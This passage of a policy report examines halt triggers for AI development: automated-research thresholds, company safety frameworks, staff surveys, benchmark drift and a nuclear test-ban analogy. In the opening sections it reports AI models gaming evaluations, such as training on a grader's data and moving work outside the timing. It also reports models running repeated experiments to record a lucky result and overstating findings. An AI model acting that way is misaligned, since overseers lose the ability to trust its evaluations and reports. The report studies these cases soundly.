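| Speed up a low-level program | 300× | 40 hours | 190× | 399× |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% | 40 hours | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 4–8 hours | 34× | 52× |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 |

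Opus 4.6 missed all three 40-hour marks, and Mythos Preview missed only one. The result in the first row also depends heavily on elicitation. With experimental scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work), Opus 4.6 reached 427× instead of 190× and would have passed that mark.

Another set of tests used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic set a line at 0.6 and was confident that any model below it couldn't do the entry-level job. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. If 0.6 had been a fixed-score halt trigger, development would have stopped at Opus 4.5, which exceeded it by 0.004. But Anthropic had chosen 0.6 to identify models that were clearly safe, and a higher score only meant that it had to examine the model more closely.

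By April, Anthropic had accepted that these tests no longer gave any evidence that its models fell short of the threshold. Mythos Preview had also found new ways to cheat. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. In the language-model task, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores.

### Asking the staff instead

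With the tests exhausted, Anthropic relied mainly on its own employees' judgment. In 2025, none of the seven researchers it asked about Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. For Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 people and reported that none believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role, even with the scaffolding likely to be available soon.

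The survey answers were less clear than that. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so someone who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent.

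Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

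The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Its title included the safety level at stake, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that this is hard.

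METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to release the model after its test scores were too high to rule out danger. He nevertheless thought the level of safeguards was right and that other companies had worse systems.

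The survey on Mythos Preview had 18 participants. One said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that to rule out a replacement, Anthropic needed results that were inconsistent with the model being one, and that a survey in which one of 18 participants said yes doesn't provide them.

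Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, made the final decision as a judgment call after talking to staff and watching how they worked. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, so it published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. In one, a user twice asked the model to check the facts in a tutorial it had written and still found errors. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement that it could record as its best result.

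These examples are persuasive evidence that the model couldn't be left to run a research project unsupervised. They don't show how often it made such mistakes, or how often new employees make comparable ones.

### What replaced the job

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its entry-level job threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, it published a rewritten policy that no longer used that threshold.

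Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to cross the new threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, relative both to the pace Anthropic would expect and to the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

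In its list of changes, Anthropic calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for dropping the comparison with an entry-level researcher's job. The most likely explanation is the complaint about subjective assessments made two weeks earlier. The reasons for later changes are clearer. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean double the productivity of researchers. In July, it decided not to count cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. It said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

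Replacing an entire research staff is much harder than replacing its most junior member, so a halt tied to the new threshold would probably come later. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be useful. It also weakened what it commits to do once the threshold is reached, and now promises to delay development mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones determine how fast development proceeds.

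The comparison with employees has survived as evidence. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers.

### Why a job is harder to measure than a test

The tasks that make up a job depend on one another. Suppose a research project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model completes the project about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). An employee who makes more mistakes but notices most of them could do better. Anthropic's staff reported this kind of gap in Mythos Preview, including weaknesses in managing vague, week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities and checking its own work.

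Counting tasks can therefore be a misleading way to judge how close a model is to the threshold. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If the remaining tasks include deciding whether a result is right, a company will still need people, and the model would not have crossed the threshold under a strict reading of "fully automate". A looser reading could stop development years earlier. The states would have to decide in advance which parts of the job a model may leave undone.

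The job also changes as people use the model. One researcher in the Sonnet 4.5 survey already spent most of the working day managing several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. If new employees spend their time directing agents and checking results, a model needs those skills to replace them. The model could improve every month and still fall short of the job, because the company stops hiring people for whatever the model learns to do. A company might even stop hiring juniors, leaving nobody to compare the model with. Defining the job as it was in a particular year would keep the standard from changing.

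Another problem is that Anthropic decided what its entry-level researchers do, whom it hired, which employees took part in the survey and what their answers meant. It also stood to lose if the survey found that the model matched an entry-level researcher. These conditions can distort the result even without bad faith. People who work with a model every day see its failures in detail, and they may compare it with the best junior colleague they remember. Another company could apply the same wording to a less demanding job and reach the threshold sooner with the same model. For a treaty, the states would need a written job description, a set of real projects and judges from outside the company.

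### Agents' research in the second half of 2026

Results from outside Anthropic support its view that models can't yet do the whole job, though none measured the job itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions and had the original authors judge the work. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The work might have satisfied a company that needed only an engineer to run experiments, but it would not have satisfied one that needed a researcher. This is a better test of the job than a programming task, because someone who knows the problem decides whether the work is good enough. But two questions are a very small sample, and to base a trigger on this test, a company would need to know how often the same authors would reject a junior researcher's first attempt.

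Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) set a harder task, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had cut training costs by 40 percent, for example, the models' methods would have cut them by 6 percent and 0.8 percent.

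Most entry-level researchers wouldn't invent a leading training method either, so the low scores are better evidence of whether models can replace a whole research staff than of whether they can replace an entry-level researcher. The models' reports are more relevant to the junior job, because they overstated the results and a supervisor has to be able to trust a new employee's account of an experiment. Epoch AI's design would suit a fixed-score trigger, such as a halt at 50 percent of the human gain, but testers can use each method only once. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task.

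Google DeepMind's figures come from its daily work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is far from full automation, but senior engineers steer their junior colleagues too. To compare a model with an entry-level employee, Google DeepMind would have to report what share of a new hire's changes need the same kind of help.

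Models do much better on research problems with a clear measure of success. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent. Two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. The same generation of models could look far better than a junior researcher or unfit to replace one, depending on which projects the states chose to represent the job.

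### Losing the agents or losing half the staff

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at institutions in several countries, including the United States and China. The paper proposes two thresholds that don't use job titles.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this test if giving up the agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. This is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's comparison, in which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI.

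Suppose that agents multiply everyone's output by m. Without the agents, the company would lose 1 − 1/m of its output, and without half its staff it would lose 1/2. The company crosses the threshold when the first loss is larger than the second, which happens when m is greater than 2. Diminishing returns to research would make both losses smaller but wouldn't change which is larger.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. If that were right, Anthropic would lose 75 percent of its output by giving up AI, compared with 50 percent by losing half its staff. It would therefore have been past Threshold One when it judged that its model couldn't replace a junior researcher. But METR's doubts about staff surveys apply here too, and if the true figure was below two, Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold.

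Threshold Two describes the danger more directly. AI agents cross it if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues proposed no metric for this threshold because they thought it was too hard to specify in advance what evidence would predict such rapid improvement.

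They called both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action." They wanted developers to have safeguards ready before reaching either one, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers and ways to detect agents that misuse computing power. Threshold One could still serve as a halt trigger if the states agreed on how to measure the two losses, but Threshold Two couldn't because the only conclusive test would be to let the agents try.

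### Is speed a better reference point?

People fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can prepare for. A threshold based on the measured speed-up of research addresses that fear more directly than one based on matching an entry-level researcher. It also covers a case that the job threshold misses. METR pointed out that AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Progress might then accelerate enormously without AI fully replacing any researcher.

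It is difficult to decide which speed to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Its staff estimated a productivity gain half as large. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview sped up overall progress less than twofold, partly because researchers still need scarce computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

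If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles that rate, the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. A halt trigger set at "twice as fast" would therefore have been met in April if it referred to code or staff productivity, but not if it referred to progress in AI capabilities. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but still not twice as fast.

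Outsiders can try to measure progress in capabilities with an index such as Epoch AI's. Using its own version, Anthropic found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it chose to divide the earlier period from the later one. Whether a trigger at double speed would have applied therefore depends on the dividing date. IFP found that Epoch AI's public index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

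Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in its own acceleration and attributed it to advances by human researchers, but said this was the evidence it was least able to share publicly. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and credited an unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Inspectors would need a company's internal records to decide between such accounts, and to judge whether a model had matched its employees.

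Speed is also a late signal. A new model's results reflect the help that earlier models gave in building it, so they can't show how much the new model will speed up the next one. And an acceleration takes time to detect. If Epoch AI's index normally rises by 14 points a year and the pace doubles, the best score will be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, barely more than the usual margin of error for a single model.

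The most practical of these reference points for a halt trigger is the productivity that a company would lose without its agents. Clymer and colleagues suggest using controlled trials, rather than employees' own estimates, to measure how much agents help. Inspectors could take the agents away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their output with the other teams' output. This wouldn't measure the pace of AI progress. The inspectors would also have to choose the projects, because a company that wanted a low result could give its teams work that agents do badly. But the trial would give a figure before a faster trend showed in capability scores, and nobody would have to agree on what an entry-level researcher does.

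## How human baselines and fixed scores change over time

An experiment that takes AI away from some researchers works only if they can still do their jobs without it and are willing to try. Both the ability and the willingness are becoming less common. Anyone who measures a human-expert baseline now has to decide whether the experts may use AI, and the baseline will change over time either way.

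If the experts are allowed to use the model being tested, they can submit its answers unchanged. Their average score should then be at least as high as the model's, unless they replace some of its good answers with worse ones. A trigger that halts development once the model outscores the experts would therefore almost never apply, however capable the model became.

Limiting the experts to older models doesn't solve this. In the network case, the penetration testers solve 62 percent of the networks on their own. Suppose they solve 78 percent with last year's model, and this year's model solves 76 percent alone. The new model is 14 points better than unaided testers but hasn't met the trigger. Next year's testers will have this year's model, so the baseline will rise again.

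Banning AI from the study can have the opposite effect, because people get out of practice. Testers who have spent two years directing AI agents may have become slower at writing attack code by hand. If their unaided score falls to 55 percent, a model that solves 58 percent triggers a halt it would have avoided before, even though the model and the danger are the same.

### METR's experiment with software developers

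In February, METR (2026) explained why it had to change an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

METR ran its first study with experienced developers between February and June 2025. In August 2025 it began a second study with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

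| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the estimates show that the returning developers went from being slower with AI to about 1.2 times as fast. But both later intervals include zero effect.

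METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were the most likely to be missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

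Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to four and a half hours each and the other two to half an hour each, so the total falls from 50 hours to 37, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the study, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

It also became harder to time the work. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't easily say how long one task had taken. Some said the quality of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI.

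METR thinks its results probably understate how much AI helps developers. It also thinks AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. A halt trigger based on this kind of measurement would tend to come too late. The error would also grow as models improve, because more people would have a reason not to work without them.

METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. It could randomly assign people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI, but then more people might refuse to join, and the study would be less able to detect an effect. It could also run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay. Two full-time weeks for 57 developers at the original $150 an hour would cost about $684,000, far less than a halt would cost.

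Inspectors at an AI company would have one advantage over METR because the company could order its employees to take part. But a team that loses its agents for two weeks may put off the work that agents do best, which is another reason for the inspectors to choose the projects in advance.

### Baselines tied to a past year

Drafters can try to prevent this drift by dating the baseline, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does for AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline." It reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can improve models by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

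The High level requires stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Critical level is therefore a conditional halt trigger, and one of its reference points is a past year.

The wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI still used the names of the two levels in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement.

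One AI research threshold in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework depends instead on whether AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates.

Much of the information OpenAI would need about its researchers' productivity in 2024 is no longer available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI only began tracking this in January 2025, after the baseline year ended. Its computing power also grew significantly, so even a complete record wouldn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

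Inspectors could try to recreate 2024 working conditions by taking today's agents away from some researchers. They would also need the AI tools that researchers had in 2024, and people who could still use them well. The workplace has changed too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A researcher without agents would now have less human help than in 2024 and would probably get less done. This would make AI's contribution look too large and could trigger a halt too early.

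OpenAI can easily collect figures on how long its agents run, but these don't measure how much the agents can do without human help. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7. This didn't give every researcher the equivalent of several assistants, because over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

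Success rates are closer to what the threshold is about, but the tasks behind them keep changing. Between March and October, the agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The Rundown AI reports that researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the same period. Better models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement.

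States could avoid much of this by measuring the baseline during the year it refers to. If they signed an agreement in 2027, they could pay researchers to complete a fixed set of projects that year, record how long the work took and how good it was, and store the software and AI tools the researchers used. Later, inspectors could give a new model the same projects without having to find people who still worked as researchers did in 2027. The projects would gradually become less like current research, however.

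### Measuring against an earlier pace

Past progress in AI is easier to reconstruct than past human work because a developer can store an old model and run it on a new test. The Rundown AI reports that METR assessed Anthropic's progress this way in November, using benchmark results on clearly defined tasks. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

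Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, is inside that interval, so the measurement doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached it. A fivefold increase, like the one in OpenAI's Critical level, is well outside it. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it hadn't run a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR's judgment is hard for outsiders to check.

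The result also depends on which years count as "historical," as it does with Anthropic's own figures. The pace on Epoch AI's index is already more than double what it was before September 2024. If the baseline is the period since then, the pace would have to double again, to about 28 points a year.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the Critical level is too permissive and impossible to measure. For instance, OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how long "several months" is.

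The numbers support the complaint that a halt could come too late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, which implies about 20 weeks per generation. If "several months" means three, a company could produce three new generations before the halt began, or about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The other route to the Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, might trigger the halt sooner, but only if people agreed on how to recognize one.

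The essay proposes that development should stop when an independent body finds that METR's 50 percent time horizon has reached two months, or about 334 working hours. This would be a clearer rule, but in the same month METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The proposed threshold is more than 20 times that limit.

### Comparing a new model with existing ones

A developer can avoid human studies by comparing a new model with those already on the market. Supporters of this approach argue that holding back the new model protects nobody if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere.

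OpenAI accepted a version of this argument when it updated its framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy had ruled out anything above "medium risk." Safety experts disagreed about the changes.

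Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let them collectively weaken their standards. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10 percent to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. Ten releases could then raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without any company breaking the rule.

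*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' hacking thresholds. Some of these have baselines that can shift over time, as in the undated biosafety comparisons. Amazon's threshold counts only help beyond what is already public, which now includes other companies' models. Some of Meta's threat scenarios involve attacks that cost significantly less than the same services on the black market. If AI makes those services cheaper, a new model has to make attacks cheaper still to cross the threshold.

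A policy can use both dated and undated comparisons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, keeps the company's 2021 baseline for the middle level of biological and chemical risk. The level below covers models with little advantage over public information or search engines, with no year specified. As search engines improve, stronger models could fit that description.

The comparison stops shifting if the rule names a particular model and the states keep a copy of it. A shifting comparison is hard to justify in a halt trigger because, although a rival's release may reduce the danger that a company's finished model adds, further training could produce abilities that nobody has yet.

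### What happened to Humanity's Last Exam

A fixed score doesn't change when experts or rival models improve, but the test can become too easy for newer models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. If two states had set a halt at 50 percent in early 2025, more than six times the best score then, a model would have reached it in less than two years.

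Part of the increase comes from how the makers chose the questions and how testers ran the exam. The makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. Those models also answered without tools, while Fable 5.2 had tools.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it.

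Inspectors can convert a threshold from one version of a test to another by running the same models on both. Suppose one model scores 60 percent on the old version and 52 on the new one, and a stronger model scores 80 and 74. A threshold of 70 on the old version is halfway between the two models' scores, so it becomes 63 on the new one. Using more models would make the estimate more reliable. Inspectors have to do this while the models still get different scores on the old version. If they all score 98 percent on it, inspectors can't use the results to work out which score on the new version corresponds to 70 percent on the old one.

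### Saturation, leaked questions and wrong answers

Several difficult tests have already reached that point. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The model also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

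Saturation doesn't prevent a halt set at 60 percent, because a model has to pass 60 on the way to 100. But if the states then accept the developer's safeguards and let it resume, they may want a higher threshold for the next halt, and a saturated test has no higher score to use. Two models with perfect scores could also differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

A high score also doesn't show how well a model does work outside the test. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. A halt trigger set at those two models' scores would have stopped development earlier than one based on doing that work to Epoch AI's standard.

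Contamination makes a halt come too early. Suppose a model can solve 55 percent of the questions it hasn't seen before on a 1,000-question test, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95 percent of those right. Its score rises to 63 percent, enough to trigger a halt set at 60 percent. A model with internet access may also find published answers during the test. Inspectors can check for both problems by giving the model new, private questions of similar difficulty. If it scores 55 percent on those, they should disregard the original score.

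Wrong official answers usually lower a strong model's score instead, because it loses points for being right. When the test's makers correct them, the score can change without anyone running the model again. Suppose they correct 50 answers on the same 1,000-question test, and the model had given the right answer to 40 of those questions and the old wrong answer to 2. It gains a net 38 points, so its score could rise from 58 percent to 61.8 percent and cross the threshold. A rule can allow for this by requiring developers to keep every answer the model gave, so that inspectors can regrade them whenever the official answers change.

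The drafters should also decide in advance when to retire a test. They could retire it once the best model scores above 90 percent, or once a check finds that more than 5 percent of the test's own answers are wrong. The old test should stay in force until its replacement is ready, or there will be a period with no trigger. If every available test is saturated, the safest default is to treat the threshold as met. OpenAI says it has treated its own thresholds as met when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached them, even without direct evidence.

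### How many attempts count

Elicitation can move a model's score a long way without any change to the model or the test. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a given network on each attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts and something reliably recognizes a success, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If the halt threshold were 50 percent, the model would score well below it with one attempt allowed and far above it with ten.

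The calculation depends on both conditions. If the model always solves the same 30 percent of networks and always fails on the rest, its attempts aren't independent, and ten attempts at each network still give a score of 30. Real models are usually somewhere in between, because some tasks are beyond them and others depend partly on luck.

Without a reliable checker, the model may find a correct answer in one attempt but submit a wrong one from another. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the model submits the first answer accepted, its chance of submitting a correct answer within ten attempts is about 80 percent instead of 97 percent.

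Extra attempts therefore matter most where success is easy to recognize. For example, a hacking model can check whether it has reached an administrator's account, but a beginner with ten different sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one is right and may have to spend weeks trying each.

Attackers can also afford more attempts as the price of running a model falls. If the price falls to a tenth, ten attempts cost what one used to. If the test always allows one attempt, inspectors can compare scores from year to year, but the scores will increasingly understate what an attacker can do. Allowing a fixed amount of money per task tracks the danger more closely, and the same model's score can then rise from 30 to 97 percent as prices fall.

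Better software and prompts have a similar effect, so OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Retesting older models is more accurate than adding a safety margin, but the developer may learn only after training a model's successor that the model crossed the threshold months earlier.

### Which errors revision can correct

The drafters can expect errors in both directions:

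| What changes | Halt comes | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the baseline study use newer AI | Too late | Limit them to tools from a stated year |
| Experts lose practice at working without AI | Too early | Use results recorded in an earlier year |
| Each new model becomes the comparison for the next | Too late | Name one model and keep a copy |
| Test questions leak into training data | Too early | Replace them with private questions |
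| People find better ways to use a model | Too late | Test existing models again |
| Defenses improve | Too early | Study the danger again, then raise the score |

The last row especially affects fixed scores. The 200 simulated networks represent companies as they were when the states signed. If real companies fix the same weaknesses, a model that solves 124 of the old networks may be able to break into far fewer real ones. A group of testers would detect this change by attacking current networks, but it would not appear in a score on the old ones.

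When the states can't tell whether a threshold will trigger a halt too early or too late, they should prefer a lower one. The developer loses time and money if a halt comes too early, but the states can lift it. By the time a late halt begins, the dangerous model already exists and someone may have stolen or released it.

Revisions have to be frequent to keep up with AI progress. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, they grow about sevenfold in a year but only by about 60 percent in three months. Between annual reviews, the hardest tasks in a test could go from out of reach to routine. Inspectors could review the tests every three months and whenever someone publishes a much better way of using existing models.

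Even frequent revision can't recover a baseline that nobody measured at the time, such as the number of experiments each OpenAI researcher ran in 2024. Revision can also be used to weaken the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sensible updating when a company publishes no record of its changes. The states could require inspectors to publish the same models' results under the old and new thresholds before each revision takes effect, so that everyone would know if a model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one before the halt was lifted.

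## What earlier treaties show about fixed limits and relative baselines

States have argued over both fixed limits and relative baselines before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to a fixed yield of 150 kilotons. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries limited their greenhouse gas emissions relative to a past year, much as OpenAI's threshold for AI research refers to 2024. The two nuclear powers argued for more than a decade about how to measure a test's yield, but both said they accepted the 150-kiloton limit. Under Kyoto, states also bargained over which past year to use as the baseline.

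### How negotiators arrived at 150 kilotons

A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the origin of the 150-kiloton figure. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer after learning overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150.

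Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily monitor any of these levels. Van der Vink and Paine thought the negotiators most likely chose 150 kilotons because it hardly affected the American weapons program. The limit did not take effect until March 31, 1976, almost two years after the signing, and the United States used the time to test warhead designs with about two to seven times the permitted yield. States that set a fixed score for AI could make the same choices, picking a number that barely restricts them and letting developers hurry to finish large models before the rule applies.

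Nobody can predict a new weapon's yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### Turning a seismic signal into kilotons

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometers away. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, explained the method in a 1988 study. An underground explosion sends P waves, a kind of compression wave, through the body of the Earth. A station measures the largest P wave's amplitude, A, in nanometers and the length of one cycle, T, in seconds. The magnitude is then:

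magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + correction for distance

Analysts average the results from many stations and convert the average into kilotons, using a formula based on explosions of known yield. The United States knew the yields of its own tests and some French tests, but very few Soviet ones.

This caused a problem because the same bomb produces different magnitudes in different places. The study's *Executive Summary* describes the rock deep under the Nevada test site as unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. Applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test therefore overestimates its yield. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton US test in Alaska.

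Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.69, a yield of about 491 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75, or 2.2, a yield of about 158 kilotons. The same signal could come from a test more than three times the limit or from one so close to the limit that the difference is well within the measurement error.

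The Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended. During the dispute, the US government subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes and then used a formula based on its own and French tests. The government kept its constants secret, but the published Nevada formula shows how much depended on the size of the correction:

| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield |
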